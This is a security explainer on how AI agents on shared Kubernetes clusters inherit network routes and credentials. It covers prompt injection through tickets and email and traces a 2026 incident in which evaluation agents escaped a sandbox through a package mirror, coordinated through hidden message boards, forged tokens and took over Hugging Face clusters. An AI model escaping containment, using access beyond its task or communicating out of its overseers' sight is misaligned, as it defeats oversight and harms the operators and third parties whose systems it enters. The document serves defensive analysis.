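# Inherited network access and leftover credentials of AI agents on shared clusters

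## How an agent on a shared cluster gets access that its task was never granted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses, step by step, which tools to call and with what inputs. Organisations often run agents on a cluster, a group of machines that runs many teams' programs under one control system (here, the open-source system Kubernetes). The Kubernetes documentation page *Multi-tenancy* says that sharing a cluster saves costs and simplifies administration. But sharing also means that each new program runs in an environment that other people set up for other purposes. An agent there can usually connect to far more programs than its task needs, and it can often use keys or passwords that somebody issued for something else. Inherited access, which security writers also call ambient access, is access that nobody granted for the task but that a program has because of where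 it runs or what its environment contains.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a cluster with 25 namespaces (named divisions, roughly one per team), 200 internal services (programs that only callers inside the company's network should use) and 300 service accounts (identities for programs, not people). The support team deploys an agent on it to read incoming support tickets and sort them into queues. The agent needs only four of the 200 services: name lookup, a gateway to the language model, the ticket system and a search index of past tickets.

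### What happens when the agent's pod starts

The support team sends a description of the agent to the API server, the front end of the control plane, which is the set of components that make decisions for the whole cluster. The description asks for a pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs. A pod holds one or more containers (packaged programs) that share a network address. The description also places the pod in a namespace. Teams in different namespaces can each have a service named "search" without a clash, and an administrator can limit a team's permissions to its own namespace. But by default, a pod in one namespace can connect to a pod in any other.

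If the description doesn't specify a service account, Kubernetes assigns the pod the default account of its namespace. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, every new namespace gets a default account, and the control plane replaces it if anyone deletes it. In the example, then, 25 of the 300 service accounts exist even though no team asked for them.

Next, according to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, a component called the scheduler picks a node, one of the machines in the cluster, for the pod. A program on that node, the kubelet, makes sure that the pod's containers run, and a network plugin gives the pod its address. Kubernetes also places a token for the service account in the pod's file system. A token is data that proves an identity, and anyone who holds it can use it unless it is bound to a particular holder. Recent versions of Kubernetes supply a token that expires and renews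 automatically; the section on finding credentials covers the different kinds. The ticket agent gets a token unless the support team switches off the automatic supply, even though it never calls the API server and so has no use for one.

A pod's address changes when the pod is replaced, so Kubernetes lets a team put a service with a stable name and address in front of the pods that do a given job. To fetch its first ticket, the agent's pod looks up a service's address by name through the cluster's name lookup (DNS). A short name leads only to a service in the pod's own namespace, but a pod can look up a service elsewhere by adding the namespace. Kubernetes' *DNS for Services and Pods* gives the example of a pod in the namespace `test` that needs the service `data` in the namespace `prod`. A query for `data` finds nothing, but a query for `data.prod` returns the address. Kubernetes' *Namespaces*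 gives the full form as the service name, then the namespace, then a fixed ending. The ticket agent can therefore look up any of the 200 services as easily as the four it needs.

Roles matter only when a program sends a request to the API server, which checks the token and then what the account may do. A role is a list of permitted actions on kinds of object, such as reading the descriptions of pods, and a binding attaches a role to one or more accounts. The default account can do little more than ask which functions the API offers until administrators add permissions. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* states that rules can only grant permissions, not deny them, and that one binding can cover every service account in a namespace or in the whole cluster. Suppose an administrator at the example company, hurrying to get a monitoring tool working, binds a role for reading pod descriptions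 to the group of all service accounts. All 300 accounts, including the ticket agent's, gain the permission. Adding another role can't take it away from the agent alone, so the administrator has to change or remove the binding.

Roles govern only requests to the API server. When the ticket agent opens a connection to another team's database, that connection doesn't go through the API server, so even strict roles can't stop it.

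### A route, a credential, or trust by location

An agent can inherit access from three sources. The first is a route, meaning that the network lets the connection through. The second is a usable credential in the pod, on the node or in a store the agent can read. The third is trust by location, where a service accepts any caller from inside the network.

Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking* states that all pods can communicate with all other pods, on the same node or on different ones, unless someone deliberately divides the network. On a cluster with default settings, the ticket agent can therefore open connections to all 200 services, fifty times as many as it needs. A pod's direct reach is the set of addresses to which it can open a connection itself. It may also have indirect reach, through a service that makes requests on its behalf. For example, a package mirror is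 an internal service that downloads software for many teams. If the agent can ask the mirror to fetch something, it may reach addresses through the mirror that it can't reach directly. A team can narrow the direct reach with a network policy, a rule about which connections a group of pods may open or accept. On some clusters such a rule has no effect, for reasons covered in the section on listing what the agent can reach.

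An agent can find credentials other than the token that Kubernetes supplies. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a common path in coding agents. The program that surrounds the model and runs its tools holds cloud keys and a model provider's key in environment variables, which are named values that a process passes on to the processes it starts. When the agent runs a command, that command also receives the keys because nobody removed them. On cloud machines, a metadata service hands out the machine's own credentials, and a pod that can reach it may obtain rights that belong to the node. Credentials can also be found in configuration files, shared volumes, and logs where a program has printed a password. Many of these are standing credentials, which stay valid until someone withdraws them, even if the job they were issued for ended years ago.

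An agent can also hold a credential that someone granted deliberately but that exceeds the task at hand. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes*, an account by practitioners, describes a diagnostic agent they ran that looks for the causes of outages. A single container held credentials for four or five separate domains, including network monitoring and log collection. Some investigations needed only the log service, which left the agent with credentials it didn't need while they ran.

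Trust by location is the hardest of these sources to see from the agent's side, because it leaves nothing in the pod to find. Suppose the example company's log store answers any query from inside the cluster without requiring a login. This may have been reasonable when one team ran everything there. Now the ticket agent can read the logs of all 25 namespaces, even though its service account has no role that mentions logs and its environment holds no password for the log store. A reviewer who examined only the agent's permissions would conclude that it had no access to logs.

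These sources work in combination. A route lets the agent connect to a service, but to get data the agent also needs a credential that the service accepts, unless the service requires none. Blocking the route stops a pod from using a database password, but the password still works from any machine that can connect to the database. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of identity and permissions in multi-agent systems, lists as a separate threat the case in which an attacker copies a token out of an agent and uses it from somewhere else. Blocking routes is often the quicker repair, but somebody still has to revoke the credential.

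### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The problem is much older than language models. Computer scientists use the term ambient authority for permissions that apply automatically to whatever a program does, without the program having to specify which permission to use. The standard example of the harm comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy, an operating-system designer, recounts what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging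 output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler is the deputy in the title. It had authority from both the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and it could not indicate which authority it was using for a given file. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the pattern using a user *U*, a deputy *D*, and a right *r* over an object *o*, written (*o*, *r*). A confused deputy occurs when *D* has (*o*, *r*) but *U* does not, and *D* exercises it as a result of a request from *U*.

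Hardy's diagnosis of when things went wrong applies almost word for word to clusters. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler an additional permission for an unrelated purpose. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. In the same way, the hurried binding for the monitoring tool changes what the ticket agent can do, even though nobody touches the agent.

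Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise its use. A user who may not write to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass to the compiler. In Kubernetes, by contrast, a service name identifies a service without authorising its use. The authority comes separately, from the pod's position in the network or from any credentials it holds, and this separation makes a confused deputy possible.

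### What changes when the program is an agent

Ordinary programs also inherit access, but most have left it unused for years. A billing program that could connect to 200 services connects only to the three in its code, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading the code. A reviewer cannot get the same assurance from an agent's code, because the agent selects its tools and their inputs at run time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives a goal, selects a tool and its inputs, observes the result, and repeats until it decides that it has met the goal. At each step, the agent can choose to use access that ordinary programs left unused.

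How far this defeats ordinary controls is debatable. InfoQ's practitioners call it impossible to write a network policy for whatever an agent may decide it needs. Their sample configuration suggests a milder view, since it lists the kinds of destination the agent may reach and extends the list as the team's trust in the agent grows. A team can decide which data sources investigations may use even though nobody can predict which ones a particular investigation will use. The difficulty mostly disappears for an agent with a narrow job, such as the ticket agent, which needs the same four services every day.

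A more serious change is that text can redirect an agent. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form, and it does not reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. Podala Narasimha points out that on a cluster this material could be a log line, a label on an object or a field in a ticket. At worst, prompt injection can make a model without tools produce bad text. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, observes that tools turn the same manipulation into wrong actions, and that broad or long-lived permissions make the result worse. The ticket agent is vulnerable because anyone who can file a support ticket can give it text to read.

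*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case of this kind. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the user's read-only restriction. The second agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service successfully verifies the caller's identity but has no way to detect that a stranger's email caused the call. The attacker needs no account on any of the systems involved, whereas the attacker at Tymshare had to be a user of the compiler.

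Writers disagree on whether to call this a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases where a logged-in user gets something through the agent that he could not get himself, such as when an employee asks for everyone's salary and gets it because the agent can read the personnel database. *Delegation Without Trust* applies the term when injected text leads an agent to misuse authority it legitimately holds, and lists separately the case in which injected text leads an agent to use permissions beyond its task. This second distinction is the useful one for someone who runs a cluster. If a malicious ticket induces the ticket agent to close other customers' tickets, the agent is misusing access it needs, so removing inherited access will not prevent the attack. But if the ticket induces the agent to query the log store, the agent is using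 access it never needed, which the company could have removed beforehand without affecting the task.

An agent can also stray beyond its task with no attacker present. When a call fails, a conventional program reports an error or repeats the call, but an agent may look for another way to its goal. InfoQ's diagnostic agent does this by design. If the evidence does not support one explanation of an outage, it forms another and queries further sources. This is useful for diagnosis, but an agent that meets a blocked or broken path may turn to services that nobody expected it to use. The agents in the July 2026 intrusions at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which the next section traces, were pursuing an assigned task.

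Podala Narasimha concludes from this that the people who secure a cluster should assume an attacker controls the agent completely, and that every safeguard should hold even then. His paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often prompt injection succeeds, and the assumption is surely too pessimistic for a well-tested agent with trusted inputs. It is still useful in practice, because reviewers who adopt it don't have to predict what the model will do, which is difficult. They can instead ask what the pod can connect to and which credentials work from there, and these questions have definite answers.

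The word "unreachable" causes confusion because engineers use it in two senses. They call an internal service unreachable when they believe the agent has no way to connect to it, and also when the service does not answer, perhaps because it has crashed or is overloaded. A connection attempt that times out shows only that the service did not answer at that moment, and it may answer an hour later. Suppose that the search index of past tickets in the invented cluster stops responding. The ticket agent still has a ticket to sort, and the log store happens to contain the text of old tickets. The log store's owners believe the agent cannot reach it, but if nobody has blocked the route and the store requires no login, the agent's query will succeed.

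## The July 2026 intrusions at OpenAI and Hugging Face, traced through the access that allowed them

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI reached the public internet from an environment built to keep them off it. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published detailed accounts, making this the best-documented case so far of agents using access that nobody had granted for their task.

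Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three reviewers came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

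The agents were taking an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers commercially with safeguards on. Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks and looked for them there.

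### OpenAI: no direct internet access, but a shared package mirror

Each evaluation run had its own container, and none of the containers involved had direct internet access. The agents installed software through a package mirror, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI ran itself. Many workloads could connect to the mirror, and the mirror could connect to the internet, so the agents could reach the internet indirectly if they got the mirror to request something other than a package.

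OpenAI reports that in a run on July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the direct connection but did not cover the route through the mirror. The agent then got out that way by exploiting a previously unknown flaw that made the mirror send requests on its behalf.

The mirror could also reach more of the internet than its job required. The first outside site that agents reached through it, on July 8, was a public bug tracker for an open-source project. A package mirror doesn't need to contact a bug tracker, so a network rule limiting it to package registries would have blocked that request, whatever flaw the agents had found in the mirror's software.

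Until early July, many of the workloads also logged in to the mirror with the same credential. The credential allowed writing, so in May agents used it to leave files on the mirror for one another without exploiting any flaw. On June 26, agents combined the credential with a flaw in the mirror's old token-refresh function, which exchanges an expiring token for a new one. The function returned a token with administrator rights to callers who held only the shared credential. An agent used that token to create a lasting user account, and the agents kept control of the mirror until it stopped working on July 4.

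OpenAI took the mirror offline on July 5 and had a rebuilt one running the next day. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the refresh function, and restarted the evaluations on July 7. By July 8 agents were on the internet again through a different flaw, so the June episode preceded the chain that led to Hugging Face but was not part of it. After OpenAI's repairs, the workloads could still connect to the mirror, and the mirror could still connect to the internet.

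The agents also left messages for each other again, this time as folder names on the rebuilt mirror. Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that used this message board between July 7 and July 13, of which 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Because so many agents could read and write in the same place, a password one agent found was soon available to hundreds of others.

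On July 13, agents used another flaw to run code inside the mirror and copy its signing key. The mirror verified administrator tokens by their signature, so anyone with the key could make a valid one. OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft, and nobody replaced the key. Agents had also left a copy of the key material in a part of the mirror's cache that callers could read without logging in. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found this copy and used it to make a new administrator token, which the mirror accepted. Agents then gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster at OpenAI and read 956 secrets from a credential store. This activity triggered the alert that began OpenAI's response, although OpenAI states that the activity played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face.

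### Credentials that anyone on the internet could find

Once outside, the agents needed access to Hugging Face. On July 10, one of them found 14 user credentials in a public dataset on the site, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them to the message board. The owners had presumably exposed the credentials by accident, and they still worked because nobody had revoked them.

The agents also needed a machine to work from. They found a web application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was running without a login, and took over the customer's container. Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary from Hugging Face's timeline, which says this container had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. The agents got in through the service that processes datasets uploaded by Hugging Face's users. This service runs on workers,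 which are pods in the production cluster, and anyone with write access could give those workers a file to open.

### Hugging Face: from one worker to several clusters

Early on July 11 (all times are UTC), agents uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to return the contents of some of its own local files. The agents had not yet run any commands on the worker, but the files included its environment variables, which held credentials for the production environment. Section 1 described the same weakness in coding agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary of the timeline, adds that the dataset loader had a list of approved web addresses, but the list did not cover file paths on the worker itself.

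About eleven and a half hours later, agents used a second flaw in dataset processing to run commands on a worker. They eventually ran code on 41 workers. From this point they advanced mainly through existing permissions and credentials.

The first of these credentials were the node's, which a worker could get from the cloud provider's metadata service. According to noze, the agents used node credentials to request new service-account tokens from Kubernetes. OpenAI reports that agents on a compromised worker used the token-issuing function and access to the kubelet to enter a more privileged workload and take control of the node.

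Late on July 11, agents used the worker's own service account. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets, and this account had permission to read the Secret of a connector for the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. Processing datasets doesn't obviously require that Secret. With the connector's credential, an agent listed about 54 cluster destinations that the tool advertised. OpenAI describes the resulting access to the cluster as equivalent to an administrator's, but limited to reading an inventory. noze makes the stronger claim that a provisioning error had placed the connector's account in `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights, so that one stolen credential gave administrator access to several clusters.

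The worker's role allowed it to read some Secrets, and one of those Secrets extended its effective permissions to clusters that the role did not mention. An identity's effective permissions are everything it can do, including through other identities it can obtain. A reviewer who looked only at the worker's role could have missed how serious this was.

Early on July 12, agents created a pod with access to the host machine in one connected cluster and another pod in a second. According to OpenAI's report, they had gone from running code in a single worker pod to administrative and host-level access on multiple clusters in under 13 hours. The report's overview describes the extent more narrowly, as administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another.

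The Secrets that agents read in Hugging Face's clusters also included a key for joining the company's private network (VPN). The agents used it to enrol the container at Modal, which had been outside that network. They could then reach code repositories that Hugging Face had protected by network location, and noze reports that they could also reach 181 enrolled devices. Network rules written for the cluster's pods could not have prevented this, because the route was created with a credential. The agents also obtained a signing key from production systems and used it to forge a token, which let them download a 731 MB private file belonging to CyberGym, another security benchmark.

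The agents took little compared with what their access allowed. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym and CyberGym. They also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories and opened a draft change to one, but the change never reached a release. Agents with a different aim could have done much more with the same credentials.

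### What held

Some of the controls worked. In one run, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary node credentials from a worker and could read the descriptions of that node and its pod, but Kubernetes refused its requests for wider listings and for Secrets. Such narrow permissions did not protect the cluster in other runs, because an agent can get around them if the node's credentials let it obtain tokens for accounts that can read Secrets.

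Limits on the rebuilt mirror at OpenAI also held for a time. On July 9, agents got the mirror to issue them year-long access tokens without logging in, but they then failed to gain administrator rights. They needed the new flaw of July 13 to get further. In another attempt, agents replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's cache with one of their own, and any evaluation that fetched the image would have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any evaluation fetched it. This seems to have been luck, since no control appears to have prevented it.

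The detailed accounts of the case don't support reports that a production database was behind a network allowlist, meaning a list of the only addresses that may connect. The allowlist that noze describes belonged to the dataset loader. According to noze, agents read the dataset service's internal database but never wrote to it, and network logs rule out bulk copying. OpenAI records that agents obtained production database credentials on July 12, but doesn't say whether any network rule stopped them from using those credentials elsewhere. Citing the case as evidence that such an allowlist works would be unwise.

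### The repairs

Both companies repaired routes and credentials as well as the faulty software. The table lists the main repairs and the access each one removes, according to OpenAI, Hugging Face and noze.

| Company | Access the agents used | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One mirror credential for many workloads | Removed it from new workloads on July 5 and 6 |
| OpenAI | Route from workloads to the mirror | Blocked it from July 20, then removed the mirror from the research environment |
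| OpenAI | Routes to the internet through shared services | Denied all outbound traffic at first, then began allowing only approved destinations |
| OpenAI | Accounts and message boards that agents had created | Removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories on the mirror |
| Hugging Face | Dataset files that could run code on a worker | Closed the code paths that allowed it |
| Hugging Face | Node credentials from the metadata service | Blocked the service for pods across the cluster |
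| Hugging Face | Permission to create privileged pods | Tightened the checks that Kubernetes makes before it accepts a new object |
| Hugging Face | Stolen keys and tokens | Revoked and replaced them, and began replacing others as a precaution |

In its longer-term design, OpenAI assumes that agents will break some part of the system. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, behind separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. The company prohibits these workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cached service for workflows that need it. It is also making it harder for workloads to alter their own network boundary, because on July 19 agents used stolen cloud credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed internal systems to the internet. Parts of this work were still under way on August 26.

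In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described more than 80,000 fragments of attack code and data that outside researchers had decoded from public link-shortening pages. Some fragments contained Hugging Face keys, and the pages had stayed online for over two months. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings and that it had revoked the keys in July. It had not known about these copies, but it did not need to find them because the revoked keys no longer worked.

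### An access failure, or new software flaws and a misbehaving model?

Several security writers treat the case as an ordinary failure to limit access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code, and recommends the standard remedies of granting few rights and issuing short-lived credentials. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides the attack into seven steps, including finding the one credential "scoped to everything", and argues that none would have surprised a security tester in 2015. noze acknowledges that unknown flaws played a part, but says the over-privileged connector, the readable signing key and the stray VPN key turned a compromise into a serious incident.

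In its report, OpenAI gives more weight to novelty, attributing the incident to a combination of previously unknown software flaws, indirect network paths and unexpected coordination among agents. The flaws were real. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff in its release notes for a later version of the mirror.

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting round its environment. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the outside reviewers attributed the agents' conduct to a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. With better training and solvable tasks, the agents would presumably have tried to break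 out less often.

The agents needed a new flaw to leave OpenAI's sandbox, and other flaws to make a Hugging Face worker disclose its files and run their commands. Once inside the worker, they seem to have relied mostly on access that had already been granted. If the worker's environment had held no secrets, pods had been unable to connect to the metadata service, and the service account had been unable to read the connector's Secret, the file-reading flaw would have disclosed little beyond the worker's source code. The second flaw would still have let agents run commands, but they would have needed another flaw to get out of the pod. They might have found one, since agents at OpenAI escaped from a container on July 19 by exploiting a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. Tighter access would have made the intrusion slower and less certain, but could not have ruled it out.

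OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, but agents were back on the internet within about two days because the route remained. This suggests that credentials alone were not to blame. The incident still fits an access failure if access includes routes as well as passwords.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They may well be right about laboratories that deliberately test the strongest models at hacking, but a company that runs an agent on its own cluster is in a different position. It usually can't retrain the model or discover unknown flaws in its package mirror, but it can decide what the mirror may connect to and which Secrets a service account may read. These decisions are more urgent because agents work quickly. Hugging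 Face's timeline, as Willison quotes it, concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", since agents can try many more paths and replace failed ones faster.

### How far the case applies elsewhere

Much of the evidence comes from the two companies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to examine only July 7 to July 13, but Wijk and colleagues give the scope as June 26 to July 13, which includes the earlier compromise of the mirror. Neither period includes July 19, so the account of the reused signing key and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster relies on OpenAI's own statements. The review also focused more on what the agents did and why than on which access grants let them do it.

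The conditions were also extreme. OpenAI asked models to attack software, removed the safeguards against doing so, and gave some of them far more time to reason than its products allow. The research model's training had rewarded persistence. An agent that sorts support tickets works under none of these conditions, so the case can't show how often such an agent would look for credentials.

OpenAI later tested how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, with and without the production set-up that customers get, including the model's standing instructions. It reports that in preliminary experiments the production set-up can reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage of the report and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The report gives neither the number of runs nor the rate without the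 production set-up, and both are needed to judge the remaining risk. If one run in ten compromised outside infrastructure without it, a 100-fold reduction would leave one in a thousand, and a company that starts a thousand such runs a day would still expect about one compromise a day.

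## Listing what the agent can reach over the network

OpenAI's network controls blocked direct connections to the internet but not the route through the package mirror. To find such a gap beforehand, a team has to list every address the agent's pod can connect to and everything the services at those addresses will fetch for it, which makes a long list on a cluster with default settings.

### From a service name to a pod

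By default, any pod in Kubernetes can connect to any other, so a pod behaves much like a separate machine on an open network. The Kubernetes documentation contrasts this with older container systems, where administrators often had to link containers on different machines by hand. Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside Job*, a study of network misconfigurations in Kubernetes applications, that most Linux distributions and large cloud providers do the opposite by default, blocking connections unless someone has allowed them.

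*Implementation of New Security Features in CMSWEB Kubernetes Cluster at CERN* (2024) gives the reason for adding network policies: pods can all connect to each other by default, so an attacker who takes over one can potentially take over all of them. That is the worst case, since an attacker who can connect to a pod doesn't necessarily control it.

When the ticket agent looks up the ticket service, it gets a stable virtual address that belongs to no particular pod. A service proxy on the agent's node then redirects the connection to one of the pods currently running the service. Some services, called headless services, have no virtual address, so a name lookup returns the addresses of the pods themselves.

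The agent can bypass the virtual address and connect directly to a pod's own address, on any port (a numbered entry point) where a program is listening, even if the service doesn't offer that port. A pod's description can declare its ports, but Kubernetes treats the declaration as documentation and doesn't enforce it. For example, Bufalino and colleagues describe a packaged version of Apache Flink, a data-processing system, that declares ports 6121, 6123 and 8081 but doesn't listen on 6121. It also listens on an undeclared port that the operating system chooses afresh at each start. A useful list therefore records addresses and ports as well as service names.

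The list should also record which pods each service sends requests to. A service finds its pods by their labels, which are tags in the pods' descriptions, and Kubernetes doesn't check whether unrelated pods have the same label. In Thanos, which stores monitoring data, Bufalino and colleagues found two components with the same label, so requests meant for one could go to the other.

An agent can learn about some services without connecting to anything. Kubernetes' *Container Environment* describes environment variables that record the address and port of each service in the container's namespace, and of the control plane's services, at the time the container was created. The example company has 200 services in 25 namespaces, so the ticket agent's variables would name about eight. A reviewer who treated these as the only services the agent can reach would miss about 192 others. Name lookup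 works for all 200, but the agent has to supply a name, which it might find in a log or a configuration file. Removing the variables or keeping a name secret does not block connections to a service.

### Destinations that a list of services leaves out

The API server, the cluster's control interface, is easy to overlook because no product team owns it. On a default network the ticket agent can connect to it, and even a pod without a token may get a response. The Stack's *public kubernetes api server numbers pass 1 million*, an article on a 2023 study by the security company Wiz, reports that Amazon's and Google's managed versions of Kubernetes accepted anonymous requests by default, but that these revealed only basic facts such as the cluster's version. Podala Narasimha's design for agents on Kubernetes removes the agent's route to the API server. The agent's pod can connect only to name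 lookup, a gateway and the model provider, and separate tool servers behind the gateway make any calls to the API server.

Nodes also have addresses, where the kubelet listens, as do programs that use the node's network instead of their own pod address, such as some monitoring programs. Network policies for pods don't affect these programs. Each cloud machine also offers the metadata service at a fixed address, which Kubernetes doesn't list among its services. Agents at Hugging Face got node credentials from the metadata service. The section on separating machines covers how to block it.

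Other routes lead out of the cluster but stay off the public internet. A company can peer two private networks, joining them so that machines in one can connect to machines in the other. It can also set up a private link, which gives a cloud service such as a managed database an address inside the company's network. A rule that blocks only public internet addresses won't stop either kind of connection.

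The agent may also be able to reach other clusters. Google Cloud's *Flat vs island mode network models* points out that Kubernetes makes no guarantees about connections between two clusters on the same network, so the agent's reach depends on how the company built the network. In a flat design, pod addresses work across the whole network, so an agent in a test cluster may be able to connect to pods in production. In an island design, pod addresses work only inside their own cluster. Pods can still connect outwards, but usually under their node's address, so a firewall outside the cluster can't distinguish the agent from other pods on that node.

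### Direct and indirect reach

Let *a* be the agent's pod, and let *D*(*x*) be the set of destinations (addresses and ports) to which a program *x* can open a connection. The agent's direct reach is *D*(*a*). For each service *s*, let *F*(*s*) be the set of destinations to which *s* will send a request chosen by its caller. A package mirror has a large *F*(*s*) because callers tell it what to download. A service that only runs fixed queries on its own database has an empty *F*(*s*). A service can only send requests to destinations it can connect to, so *F*(*s*) is a subset of *D*(*s*).

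A team can draw this as a diagram with a point for each destination. Arrows run from the agent to everything in *D*(*a*), and from each service *s* to everything in *F*(*s*). The agent's total reach *R* is everything that can be reached from the agent by following arrows. The team computes *R* in rounds, starting with *R*₀ = *D*(*a*). Each round forms *R*ₙ₊₁ by adding *F*(*s*) to *R*ₙ for every service *s* in *R*ₙ, and the team stops when a round adds nothing. The indirect reach is the union of *F*(*s*) over every service *s* in *R*.

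A destination can be within both an agent's direct reach and its indirect reach. Suppose the ticket agent can query the log store directly, and can also reach a dashboard that forwards any caller's query to the log store. If someone blocks the direct connection, the agent can still query the log store through the dashboard unless the dashboard is restricted too.

Drawing an arrow for every connection a service can make would be a mistake, because on a default cluster the diagram would link everything to everything. But drawing arrows only for intended requests is too optimistic, because software has flaws. OpenAI ran its mirror to supply packages, yet agents used it to contact a public bug tracker. A team can allow for this by computing *R* twice, first with *F*(*s*) as designed and then with *F*(*s*) = *D*(*s*) for every service that makes requests for its callers. The first result holds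 if those services work correctly, and the second if attackers can make them connect anywhere the network allows. A large difference between the two suggests which services most need their own network restrictions.

Some arrows come from channels that nobody meant to open to callers. Concourse, a system for building and testing software, has a web component that controls a set of workers through encrypted tunnels. The tunnels open at ports on the web component, which only that component should be able to use. But Bufalino and colleagues found that on a default cluster, any pod could connect to these ports and send commands to the workers. They were able to start their own containers and edit running jobs. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the web component to each worker. A reviewer who read only the list of services would miss it, because the operating system assigns these ports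 while the program runs.

### Configuration, observed traffic and connection tests

*Network Services Anomalies in NFV* (2022), a survey, divides methods for checking virtual networks into static analysis, which works from configuration, and dynamic analysis, which sends test packets. For an agent, it makes sense to start with static analysis, then look at real traffic, and then send test packets.

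To check the configuration, the team first collects the cluster's services, pods, node addresses and network policies, along with the cloud network's routes, firewall rules, peerings and private links. For each destination, the team then checks whether any rule blocks a connection from a pod with the agent's labels in the agent's namespace. Software can automate this. The survey describes Tiros, which models a customer's network on Amazon's cloud and uses theorem provers to answer questions about reachability. *KATch* (2024), which presents a verifier for network programs, shows how to check every pair of *n* machines with *n* queries instead of one per pair. For 200 machines, this takes 200 queries instead of nearly 40,000.

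Configuration can reveal routes that nobody has used yet, but it can also mislead. Kubernetes relies on the network plugin to enforce network policies. Some simpler plugins don't support policies, and an administrator can also set up the network without that support. Kubernetes still accepts and lists the policies, so the cluster looks restricted even though the policies block nothing. Configuration can also overstate access. *Final Service Provider DevOps concept and evaluation* (2016) warns that a path in a network graph doesn't guarantee that all traffic gets through, because equipment along the way may drop some of it.

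Security tools can also miss ports that are open but undeclared. Bufalino and colleagues tried 11 tools, and none reported such ports. Tools that read only configuration files can't detect them. The tools that examined a running cluster mostly retrieved its configuration from the API server and did not check which ports were open.

The team can then compare the computed list with logs of the connections the agent's pod has made. If a logged connection is missing from the list, the list is wrong, often because somebody forgot a route. The agent may not need a listed destination that never appears in the log. Traffic logs don't show connections the agent could make but hasn't. This gap matters less for a conventional program as its log grows, but an agent may choose a new destination because of one unusual ticket.

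A log doesn't show whether a connection was legitimate. Bufalino and colleagues therefore criticise security platforms that generate policies from recorded traffic, because the method works only if all of that traffic was intended. The agent's log also covers only its direct connections. If the agent requests a file from a mirror, its log shows the connection to the mirror, but only the mirror's log shows where the file came from.

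Finally, with the service owners' permission, the team tests connections from the agent's own pod or an exact copy of it. Tests from an engineer's laptop or another namespace won't do, because different rules may apply there. The team only needs to open and close each connection, without trying to log in. The test should include one destination that ought to work and one that a policy ought to block. If the second connects, the network isn't enforcing the policy.

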